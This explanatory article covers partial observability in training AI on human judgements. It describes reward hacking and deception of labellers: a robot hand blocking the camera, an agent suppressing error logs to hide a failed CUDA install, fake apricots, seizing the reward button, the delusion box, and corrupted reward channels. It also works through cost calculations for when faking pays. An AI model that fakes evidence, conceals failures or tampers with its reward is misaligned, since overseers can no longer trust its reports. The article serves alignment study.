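# Partial observability in training on human judgements: why observations can look good while the underlying state is bad

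## States, observations and labels

In the training of AI systems on human judgements, partial observability means that the people who judge a system's behaviour see only part of what it did. Developers rely on such judgements because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Most people can tell a clean table from a dirty one, but it is far from clear how to express the difference as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. So developers show people samples of behaviour, ask which is better, and train the system to produce more of what they chose. Anything these people did not see affects the training only through their guesses about it.

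An early example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. The people judging it saw a flat video image in which the hand seemed to be grasping the object, although in the simulation it had grasped nothing. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, and they report that this fixed this particular problem.

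Almost nothing else has been published about the hand. The post describes it in three sentences and an animation, but does not give the number of training runs or how often people were fooled. The research paper behind the post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), does not mention the hand. Later accounts vary slightly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a claw and a ball, and adds that the humans gave the policy high reward by mistake. DeepMind (2020) describes the agent hovering in front of the object. The case is very weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it is useful because the whole mechanism is visible and each term the subject needs has an obvious counterpart in it.

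### The terms, with the hand as the example

The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the judgement, whether or not anyone sees it. In the hand example, which Ngo and colleagues describe with a ball as the object, the state includes each finger's position in three dimensions, the ball's position, and whether the fingers are touching the ball.

The *labeller* is the person or program whose judgement trains the system, and the *observation* is what the labeller sees of the state, in this case the video image. An *observation function* takes a state s and returns an observation O(s). For the robot hand, this function consists of the camera and the software that draws the scene, which discard most of the information about distance from the camera. The white lines changed the observation function but not the task or what the labellers wanted.

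Most writing on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, uses "observation" for what the *system* receives. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the observation function in that sense, and full observability as the special case where the function is the identity, so the observation is the state. Christiano and colleagues use the word the same way. In the robot hand problem, the mathematics is the same, but the labeller has the restricted view.

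A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions: given the situation, it assigns a probability to each action available. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, and the *return* of that sequence is its total value. If R(s) is the value of being in state s, then

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later states count for less (at γ = 1 they all count equally). When R expresses the labeller's own values and the states are the ones that really occurred, G is the *true return*. Suppose she assigns one point to every second in which the hand holds the ball, with γ = 1. A two-second clip of a firm grasp then has a true return of 2. A two-second clip of a hand hovering in front of the ball has a true return of 0, however it looks.

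The labeller need not be human. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using as the labeller a program called Robometer that takes eight video frames and returns a probability of success. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. This resembles the robot hand example, except that the frames do show which drawer opened, whereas the people watching the hand lacked the depth information they needed. More careful viewing could in principle correct Robometer's error, but it could not supply information missing from the picture.

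### What the system has and the labeller lacks

The system and its labeller need not have the same information. A footnote in OpenAI's post gives an example. To compare human feedback with a hand-written goal, the developers wrote a reward formula for a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The formula uses the robot's motor commands and a list of numbers from the simulator, including the robot's height and several velocities. A labeller judging the same robot sees only a video clip a second or two long.

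Christiano and colleagues knew about the gap and tried to keep it out of their experiments. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which labellers cannot see in a clip, so the researchers removed the penalty. They also told labellers to base their decisions only on events they had seen in the clip. In the pendulum-balancing task, the pendulum could drift off the side of the screen, so labellers were told to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one they could not see. With 700 comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, but the researchers had adjusted these tasks to fit what a labeller could see.

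In their formal analysis, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the policy has access to the complete state and the labeller has only observations. This is an idealisation, since no real system has access to everything, but it isolates the case that matters, where the system can act on a fact that the labeller does not have.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward function from human judgements and trains a policy to maximise it. The version by Christiano and colleagues works as follows.

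1. The current policy acts in its environment and produces sequences of behaviour.
2. The algorithm cuts out pairs of segments, one to two seconds long, and shows them to a labeller as video clips. She picks the better one, or calls a tie, or answers that she can't tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign numbers to behaviour in such a way that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
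4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible.

The steps run at the same time, and people keep comparing new behaviour. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal and the policy exploited what it missed. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley more or less indefinitely.

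When a labeller answers "can't tell", the algorithm drops that comparison from the data. This removes the cases where she noticed that her view was insufficient, while confident labels from labellers who didn't notice stay in. The instructions for the video games also asked people to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused.

The procedure for language models is much the same, with text in place of video. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, ask labellers to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to maximise the learned reward, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.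 They include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for the sort of text it was fitted on.

Rafailov and colleagues propose an alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same target without a separate reward model. A known formula gives the best policy for any reward under that penalty. They rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, substitute this expression into the model of how labellers choose, and fit the policy directly to the recorded choices.

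### The choice model

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how value leads to choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two sequences A and B, the probability that the labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in returns. The probability is one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's return increases relative to the other's. The positive number β sets how strongly choices depend on this difference. A labeller with a large β nearly always picks the better sequence, while one with β close to 0 chooses almost at random. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

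In the earlier example, the clip of the firm grasp has a return of 2 and the clip of the miss has a return of 0. With β = 1, the difference of 2 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so a labeller who can see which clip is which should choose the grasp about 88 times in 100.

Developers use the formula in reverse during training, to infer the unknown returns from people's choices. If people prefer the first clip 88 times in 100, the fitted difference in returns is about 2. Enough comparisons determine all the differences. They can't determine the absolute level, because adding 10 points to every sequence would change no choice, but this is harmless because it wouldn't change which policy is best either. Lang and colleagues restate the general result, which they credit to Skalse and colleagues, that unlimited comparisons from a labeller who follows the model determine the return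 function up to an added constant, and therefore the best policy.

Real people are less consistent than this, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, however large the difference between the clips. This lowers the 88% in the example to about 84% and caps the probability at 95%. The adjustment handles lapses of attention, which cause errors in both directions, but it was not meant for an error that everyone makes in the same direction, such as mistaking a hovering hand for a grasping one.

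### The assumption about what the labeller sees

In the formula, G(A) and G(B) are returns of state sequences, so the model assumes that the labeller compares what happened in each case. She can only do that if her observations give her the states, or at least everything in them that she cares about. Lang and colleagues point out that standard RLHF assumes this full view without stating it. They replace it with a labeller who forms beliefs about the states from what she saw and chooses by the return she expects. They argue that the assumption carries over to DPO because DPO fits the same choices. The guarantee that choices reveal the best policy also depends on this assumption.

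Observations can leave out part of the state in ordinary circumstances, such as when an assistant's tool calls are hidden from the user. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT with web browsing, as it worked when they wrote. The model read pages that the user did not see, but the user could still rate the answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback. If a page fails to load and the model fills the gap with a guess, the state includes the failed page, but the user sees and rates only a fluent paragraph.

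In the other case nobody hides anything, but there is too much to read. Software agents carry out programming tasks through long series of commands and leave a log of everything they did. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 such logs and found an average of 35,664 lines and about three million characters, or half a million words per task at six characters per word. For one combination of agent and model, the average was 144,587 lines. They also gave five people 25 of these logs each in a plain command-line viewer, and ten minutes to find five things, such as a log in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times. Only 2 of the 25 answers were correct. With a viewer that draws each log as a graph, the same people got 21 right. The study is small, everyone used the graph second, and Jyu and colleagues concede that the questions may favour a visual tool,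 so the gap between the viewers may well be exaggerated. The low score with the raw logs is harder to dismiss, because the questions concerned only surface features such as length and repetition. Establishing whether the agent had done its job properly would take longer.

The observation is what the labeller actually sees, so any part of a log that she doesn't read is unobserved, even if she could have read it. In practice, she may see only the end of the log or the finished product. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, notes that the directions an agent tried and abandoned leave no trace in the final product, so recovering them may mean searching the intermediate entries. Some agents attach a summary to the log, and a labeller with more runs to judge has good reason to read the summary instead.

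## Why some good and bad states get the same label

A labeller who judges long agent runs by their summaries will treat any two runs with the same summary alike, even if the agent did the work in one and not in the other. The general argument has four steps:

1. The label depends only on the observation.
2. A good state and a bad state give the same observation.
3. Therefore both states get the same label.
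4. Therefore the labels give a learner no reason to value the good state above the bad one.

A labeller might judge a cleaning robot's work from one photograph of each room. A tidy room and a room with all its mess shut in a cupboard can produce the same photograph, so she labels both "good". A learner that has only her labels cannot learn that she would mind the hidden mess.

This is an instance of a standard argument in statistics. In *Task-Aware Identifiability*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) group together states that a given way of observing cannot distinguish, then ask whether any group contains two states that must be separated for the task. If one does, no procedure that uses only the observations can be right about both. They stress that this limit does not depend on the learner, so a larger network or a longer training run does not remove it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations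 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of problems with RLHF, concludes for reward models that no function of what the labeller sees can give the desirability of what happened.

### How well the steps hold

The label depends only on the observation, almost by definition, because the observation is whatever the labeller sees. If she opens the cupboard, she has a richer observation, and the argument must be applied to that instead. Mood and carelessness also affect her labels, but as long as they don't vary with the contents of the cupboard, the chance of "good" is the same for both rooms. The one real exception is her knowledge of the robot, because she might judge the same photograph differently depending on which robot had cleaned the room.

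Whether a good and a bad state give the same observation depends on the task. The photograph also doesn't show the cupboard's back wall, but this is harmless if all it hides is the wall's colour, because she doesn't care what colour it is. Two rooms that look alike at the end may have looked different during the cleaning, so a video might show the robot filling the cupboard.

Two states can be hard to tell apart even when their observations differ slightly. Jiao and colleagues restate a formula for the lowest error rate any judge could achieve, which is (1 − d)/2 if the two rooms are equally common. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. With identical photographs, d is 0 and the best possible judge is wrong half the time. If a full cupboard bulges visibly one time in ten and an empty one never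 does, d is 0.1 and the best error rate is still 45%. More independent photographs gradually reveal which room it is if d is above 0, but they don't help if d is 0, because two states that give the same distribution for one photograph also give the same distribution for a hundred. A photograph from a new angle may still help, since it changes how the room is observed.

The last step also assumes that nothing else guides the learner. The evaluator's labels for other observations can sometimes supply the missing information if the learner has a model of how she forms her beliefs. The learner may also have an inductive bias toward certain rules.

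### A thousand rooms that look tidy

Suppose 1,000 rooms look tidy in their photographs. Of these, 950 are tidy and 50 have mess hidden in a cupboard. The labeller calls all 1,000 "good" and is right 95% of the time, so anyone who checked her labels by opening the cupboards would conclude they were very accurate.

Now suppose that a robot trained on these labels learns only to put mess in cupboards. It produces another 1,000 rooms with the same photographs, and she labels them all "good" again. All of these labels are wrong, though she is as careful as before. If a tidy room is worth 1 point to her and a room with a full cupboard is worth 0, she expects 950 points from each set of rooms, which is correct for the first set, but the second is worth 0.

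If a policy hides the mess in a share h of its tidy-looking rooms, the label "good" is right for the remaining 1 − h. The labeller's 95% accuracy therefore depends on how the rooms were produced as well as on her judgement, and it does not carry over to another policy. Testing her on fresh rooms from the original source would not reveal the problem, because she would still score about 95%. Jiao and colleagues make a related distinction between ambiguity, which exists whenever two states share an observation but differ in what matters, and risk, which also depends on how often such states occur. An ambiguity that almost never arises under one policy carries almost no risk there, but another policy can produce it every time.

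Even perfect labels can fail in this way. *Environmental goals*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, imagines an agent that must put an apricot on a plate while a person watches and presses a reward button whenever she sees one there. At first, the designers restrict the agent's actions during training so that only a real apricot earns the reward. They then allow more actions, including easier ways of getting the reward, such as using fake apricots. The article predicts that an agent trained by current methods would learn to produce apricots and later switch to the easier methods, but notes that nobody had tested this. Similarly, a tidying robot might have arms too short to reach the cupboard. Every room it leaves looking tidy would be tidy, but a labeller's perfect record with that robot would not show that she could correctly judge the rooms of a robot with longer arms.

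### Noise, misunderstanding and disagreement

Labels can also be wrong for reasons other than a blind spot, and some of these errors are easier to fix. Suppose the labeller presses the wrong button one time in ten, regardless of the room. A tidy room then gets "good" 90% of the time and a visibly messy one 10% of the time, and collecting more labels makes this difference clearer. A room whose mess is hidden in a cupboard also gets "good" 90% of the time, so collecting more labels doesn't help tell it apart from a tidy one.

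*Label Noise* (2024) restates the theory that, for the simplest kind of random error, the classifier that does best on the noisy labels also does best on the clean ones. This guarantee does not extend to errors that depend on the example. For those, Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data distribution. The cupboard example is an extreme case, since the labels are always right for tidy rooms and always wrong for rooms where the mess is hidden.

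Language models often tolerate a surprising amount of random error in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic checkers, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with rewards reversed on 30%. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. Reward models seem to degrade gradually. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), they scored 0.804 on a standard test with 25% random labels, 0.722 with 75%, and close to the chance level of 0.5 only when every label was random. Noise therefore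 often averages out, but how much is tolerable depends on the model and the task. This applies only to random noise, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that errors in real data are often systematic.

The theory in *Checking the Checkers* explains why the blind spot is different. It defines J as the rate at which correct answers earn a reward minus the rate at which wrong answers do. Learning speed should be proportional to J when J is positive, and training should drift when J is 0. Reversing 40% of rewards leaves J at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which was enough for Qwen to learn. The theory is only approximate, since Llama collapsed at a J of 0.4. J is exactly 0 for the choice between tidying a room and hiding its mess, so training should drift between the two.

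Misunderstanding is harder to separate from a blind spot, because it too produces errors that depend on the example. Here the labeller has the relevant fact in front of her but fails to notice it or see what it means. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models her choice between two answers by changing the Bradley–Terry formula. The log-odds that she picks the better answer (the logarithm of the probability that she does, divided by the probability that she does not) become

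η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that she would find after full deliberation, β is the attention she gives to this comparison, and η is any pull unrelated to value, such as a liking for a familiar format. Take η = 0. A large difference of 2 with attention of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.2, so she picks the better answer 55% of the time. A small difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 gives the same 55%. Ordinary reward modelling would treat both as near-ties.

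Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the single set of scores that best fits these preferences ranks B above A. The strong preference for B over C raises B's score, and the two weak preferences for A don't offset this.

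Real votes show some evidence of such inconsistencies. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and found more circular preferences than a single quality scale plus chance would produce. Uneven attention may explain this, but Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could have the same effect.

Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate value from attention and other influences on choice, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct misunderstanding either. More time, expertise or help with the analysis can, because these raise β while leaving the observation unchanged. They cannot remove a blind spot, just as studying a photograph of a closed cupboard will not reveal what is inside. This suggests testing a wrong label by asking whether an ideal judge, given exactly what the labeller saw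 and unlimited time, would get it right. If so, the labeller misunderstood something, and if not, she had a blind spot.

By this test, a part of a log that she never opened is a blind spot, and a part that she read but misjudged is a misunderstanding. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists the two separately. It gives the example of checking a model's summaries of passages, which is hard even when everything is visible. People missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit.

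Response times might help developers find misunderstandings. In a dataset that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A slow answer can therefore be a sign that a labeller found the comparison hard. Response times would probably not flag the cupboard, because the photograph looks clearly tidy and the labeller would answer quickly.

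People can disagree about values even when they all see everything. Two people may stand in the same room, with every door open, and disagree about whether books stacked on the floor make it untidy. The survey of RLHF cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among labellers and between labellers and researchers, though some of the disagreement must come from mistakes. More labels can show how opinion divides but can't make people agree. A blind spot, however, tends to produce agreement. Everyone who sees the photograph agrees that the room is tidy, and they may all be wrong. High agreement between labellers is therefore not evidence that they saw enough.

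### When one observation is more informative than another

If the observation is the problem, the obvious response is to give the labeller a better one, and statistics defines "better" precisely. One observation is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could generate the second from it without knowing the state. A colour photograph is more informative than a black-and-white copy because the copy can be made from the photograph, but the colours can't be recovered from the copy alone. Generating the second observation may involve chance. For example, someone with a sensor that always reports correctly whether the cupboard is full can imitate a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time by reversing the reading at random one time in ten.

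*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for what a person can learn about the state when an AI assistant affects what she sees. The paper requires that the same procedure work for every state, because otherwise she would need to know the state already to choose the procedure.

The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if, for any decision, it allows every result the other allows, or a better one. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever the less informative experiment's outcome can be generated from the more informative one's, and proved the converse for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the work beyond experiments with finitely many outcomes.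 The two conditions are equivalent in general, so a signal that can be generated from another is never more useful to an ideal decision-maker.

A more informative observation can remove blind spots but can't add any. If two states give the same richer observation, anything generated from it by the same procedure is also the same for both. But the added information may not remove the blind spot that matters. A sharp photograph of a room is more informative than a blurred one, but it still doesn't show what is in the cupboard. Often neither of two observations is more informative than the other. A camera inside the cupboard and a camera under the bed each show something the other misses, so which is more useful depends on where the robot might put the mess.

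Blackwell's result assumes someone who makes the best use of every signal. A real labeller may do worse with the full log than with a short summary, because she can work out the summary from the log only if she has time to read it.

### Whether a preference for simple rules would help

A learner has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some of the rules that fit its data over others. If it prefers simple rules, it might learn "the room is tidy" rather than "the room looks tidy to a person with this photograph", because the second rule seems to require a model of cameras and people as well as rooms. Lang and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that no algorithm can pick out the true return function from those that fit the feedback "without further assumptions or inductive biases".

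How much this helps depends on what the reward model receives. If it receives only the photograph, simplicity makes no difference, because any rule must give both rooms the same score. The objection is most convincing when the reward model receives the full state and no room in the training data has mess in its cupboard. Both rules then fit every label, so a preference for the simpler one decides between them. But the labels cannot correct this preference if it is wrong, as Xing argues about priors in general. A similar dispute arises over models trained to report what happened.

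In the example of the thousand rooms, 50 rooms look tidy but aren't, so the intended rule, "the room is tidy", gets 50 labels wrong, while "the room looks tidy" gets them all right. Suppose the learner assumes that labellers make random errors 5% of the time. Each of the 50 rooms then favours the unintended rule by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Measured in bits, the unit also used for the length of a rule, this evidence comes to about 4.2 bits per room and 212 bits in total, or roughly 27 characters of text. The unintended rule requires an account of how people interpret photographs, which could easily be longer than that, so 50 rooms may not be enough to make the learner prefer it. But if the robot starts to hide mess during training, it will produce thousands more such rooms, and each one labelled "good" is more evidence for the unintended rule.

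### Whether the labeller can allow for what she cannot see

A labeller who knows that a cupboard may hide mess can allow for this when she values a photograph of a tidy-looking room. If she thinks that 5% of such rooms have mess in the cupboard, she can value each at 0.95 points, and if she thinks half of them do, at 0.5. A photograph with the cupboard open and empty would still be worth 1, so the robot could score higher by leaving the door of an empty cupboard open. But she still has to give two rooms the same value if their photographs are the same.

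Lang and colleagues give an example where the labeller's suspicion is enough to stop training from favouring concealment. A software agent has to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors, and the labeller sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention CUDA, she considers two explanations: the agent hid a failed installation, or it never tried. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours an agent that hides its errors. Above a certain level of suspicion, training favours an agent that installs the package with ordinary logging, which she can distinguish from hiding because it produces a different log. In their simulations, the switch came exactly where the theory predicted.

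Lang and colleagues note that a labeller who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its environment would be right on average even if she saw nothing. Emmons and colleagues prove that someone who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs about the state, so that things she considers 5% likely happen 5% of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know the rule by which it changes.

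An evaluator's label no longer depends only on the observation if she knows how often each robot hides mess. If she were told that one robot always hides mess and another never does, she could value the same photograph at 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Lang and colleagues call such exact knowledge unrealistic, and training makes it even harder to have, because an estimate that a robot hides mess in 5% of tidy-looking rooms may become badly wrong as the robot's policy changes. Even if she knew that a robot had hidden mess in exactly 50 of 1,000 tidy-looking rooms, she could not tell which 50, so she would have to give all 1,000 the same label.

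## Why producing good evidence can pay better than producing good outcomes

If a labeller gives the same label to a tidy room and a room with hidden mess, a robot trained on those labels has no reason to prefer either. Its choice then depends on something else, often time, and pushing everything into a cupboard is quicker than putting it away. Hiding the mess can also get more reward than tidying, because a robot that tidies properly sometimes fails to finish, and an unfinished room looks untidy.

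In the apricot example, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the designers intend the labeller to press the reward button only for a real apricot. The Arbital article lists four other ways for the agent to get its reward:

1. The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the labeller.
2. It takes control of the button.
3. It changes how a press of the button reaches it as a reward.
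4. It takes control of the channel that carries the reward.

When the agent uses a fake apricot, the labeller still presses the button herself and believes she is right to. The other three methods bypass her, so giving her a better view of the plate would not prevent them. Yudkowsky treats all four as one problem because the designers have trained the agent to bring about a signal, and that signal can occur without an apricot.

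### How a wider range of actions breaks the link

Yudkowsky's toy problem describes the two phases of the apricot agent's training more precisely. The environment consists of variables E₁ to Eₙ, where E₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. At each step the agent receives a complex input S, which represents the video camera, and a reward R, then chooses an action.

In the first phase, the designers might clip every number the agent outputs to between 0 and 0.5, so that the agent can affect only some of the variables. The others stay at 0, so R equals E₁. In the second phase, the clipping is removed. The agent can then set the remaining variables to values that give a reward even though E₁ is 0, and this is easier than producing apricots.

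Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Let E₂ be 1 when there is a plastic apricot on the plate, let the agent need an output above 0.5 to make one, and let R be 1 if either variable is 1. E₂ is 0 throughout the first phase, so an agent that pursues real apricots and an agent that pursues the reward behave identically and get the same reward, and the designers cannot tell from first-phase data which one they have. Once the clipping ends, the agent that pursues the reward switches to plastic apricots whenever they are easier to provide.

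Yudkowsky adds that the agent should at some point be able to interfere with its own camera, for example by putting a TV screen in front of it. Otherwise, an agent could appear to solve the problem by pursuing a pattern in S that matches E₁ only because the simulation gives the agent no way to break the match.

### When faking pays

The toy problem leaves open how much easier the fake has to be. Suppose that a "good" label is worth 1 to the agent. Honest work succeeds with probability p and costs c_h, so it is worth

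p − c_h

A fake earns the label unless the labeller catches it, which happens with probability d. In that case the agent gets nothing for the label and pays a penalty L. If faking costs c_f, it is worth

(1 − d) − dL − c_f

The costs stand for time and effort. They matter even if nobody subtracts them from the reward, because a slower agent collects fewer rewards in the same time.

Suppose p = 0.7, d = 0.1, and the effort required is 0.3 for honest work and 0.1 for faking. Honest work is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Faking is worth 0.9 − 0.1L − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.1L, which is twice as much if there is no penalty. For honest work to be worth more, L, the penalty for a detected fake, has to be more than four times the reward for a good label.

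The penalty needed rises steeply as detection gets rarer, from 9 at d = 0.05 to 49 at d = 0.01. If the fake produces exactly the same observation as honest work, and nobody looks further, d is 0 and no penalty makes a difference. Spot checks help because they raise d.

These figures assume that the agent must choose one method at the start. If it can try honestly first, notice that it has failed, and then fake with the same effort and risk, deterring the fake takes a higher penalty. The software agent that suppresses the error messages of a failed CUDA installation is in this position. At L = 4, an honest attempt with a fake in reserve is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is more than either honest work or faking alone. Covering up a failure is worthwhile until L reaches 8, where the fake is worth nothing. A penalty between 4 and 8 would therefore produce an agent that usually does the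 work and conceals its failures.

Honest work can also win without any detection. With d = 0, it pays better when

c_f − c_h > 1 − p

For training to favour honest work, faking has to take more effort than honest work, by a margin greater than the chance that honest work fails. If there is a bowl of apricots beside the plate, p is close to 1 and moving one takes very little effort, whereas making a convincing plastic apricot takes some. Training would then produce real apricots even if the labeller could never tell the difference. With the earlier figures for honest work, however, the effort of faking would have to exceed 0.6.

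As an agent becomes more capable, it gets better at the task, which raises p and lowers the honest cost, but it also gets better at faking, which lowers c_f and probably d. In the toy problem, the clipping makes the fake impossible and the second phase makes it easy, while getting apricots is no easier than before. Whether real systems follow the same pattern depends on the task. The pressure to fake should be greatest where the work is hard even for a capable system but looking good is easy.

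### The delusion box

The earliest formal treatments looked at agents that deceive themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what perfect pursuit of a given objective would lead to.

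Ring and Orseau place what they call a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program that the box applies to the observations coming back. At first the box leaves the observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau then consider four agents that differ in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent values a reward that arrives as part of its input, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It will do so at the latest when its belief that there is a box exceeds

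1 / (2 − r̄)

where r̄ is the reward it expects per step without the box. With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds. An agent that already earns close to the maximum has little to gain and must be nearly certain.

The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 when its inputs show that it has reached its goal, and it does better the sooner this happens. It uses the box if success can be shown in fewer inputs than the number of actions needed to achieve it. If achieving success takes ten actions and showing it takes three inputs, the agent needs to assign a probability of only 2^(3−10), or about 0.8%, to the box existing. As in the comparison of effort, even a doubtful shortcut becomes attractive when the honest work is harder.

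The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is trivial to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from inputs it generates itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect, but do not show, that the learning version will behave the same way. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs.

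A goal-seeking agent that uses the delusion box blinds itself, because it replaces what it receives from the world. In training on labels, a robot that puts its hand between the camera and the object blinds only the labeller. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that when the agent and the reward function share the same inputs, the agent's own need for information partly discourages it from corrupting them, and that this disincentive disappears when their inputs differ. A labeller with her own camera has different inputs from the robot, so the delusion box, if anything, understates the incentive to fake evidence.

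The same paper gives a solution in principle. If some fixed rule of action reliably performs the task, a reward function can use the entire history of actions and give reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. Faking would mean departing from the rule, so the reward would stop. The paper acknowledges that this may be impractical. Someone would have to know a reliable way of doing the task and then follow every action closely enough to notice a deviation, which a labeller with a partial view cannot do.

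### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a more general problem that includes faulty sensors, software bugs and misinterpretation as well as deliberate interference. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent receives:

received reward = C_s(true reward)

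"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses a function C to map the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. In most states C changes nothing. In one example, however, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C gives 1 there whatever the true reward. The paper measures an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy chosen by someone who knows which world the agent is in.

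Their first result is that no agent can do well if there are no limits on how rewards may be corrupted. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and corruption hides the difference, so the agent receives the same rewards in both and acts the same way. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy could earn 90 points of true reward in the first world and the worst could earn 10. The best and worst totals in the mirror world are then also 90 and 10. An agent that earns 70 in the first world earns 30 in the second, so its regrets are 20 and 60. They average 40, half of the 80 points that separate best from worst, and every policy has the same average. Hence any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

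The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead. But the reward for cakes could be the false one, and the robot can't tell which from its rewards alone. Everitt and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since they allow every possible corruption, and the received reward then has no fixed connection with the true one. The result is mainly a reason to state one's assumptions about the errors.

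A second result is more surprising because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, most states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the received reward only as evidence about it. They construct a set of such worlds in which this agent does as badly as an ordinary reward maximiser. After exploring, the agent settles on the state where the evidence looks best, because it cannot tell which evidence is false. In one of the worlds, that state is corrupt and worth almost nothing. With 100 states open to corruption, the loss approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

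The paper proposes two solutions. The first, *decoupled* feedback, lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so if the observed reward is corrupt and too high, no other evidence contradicts it. With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any good. If feedback from at most q states is corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can check each state from one known to give uncorrupted feedback, or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be right and the agent can go with the majority.

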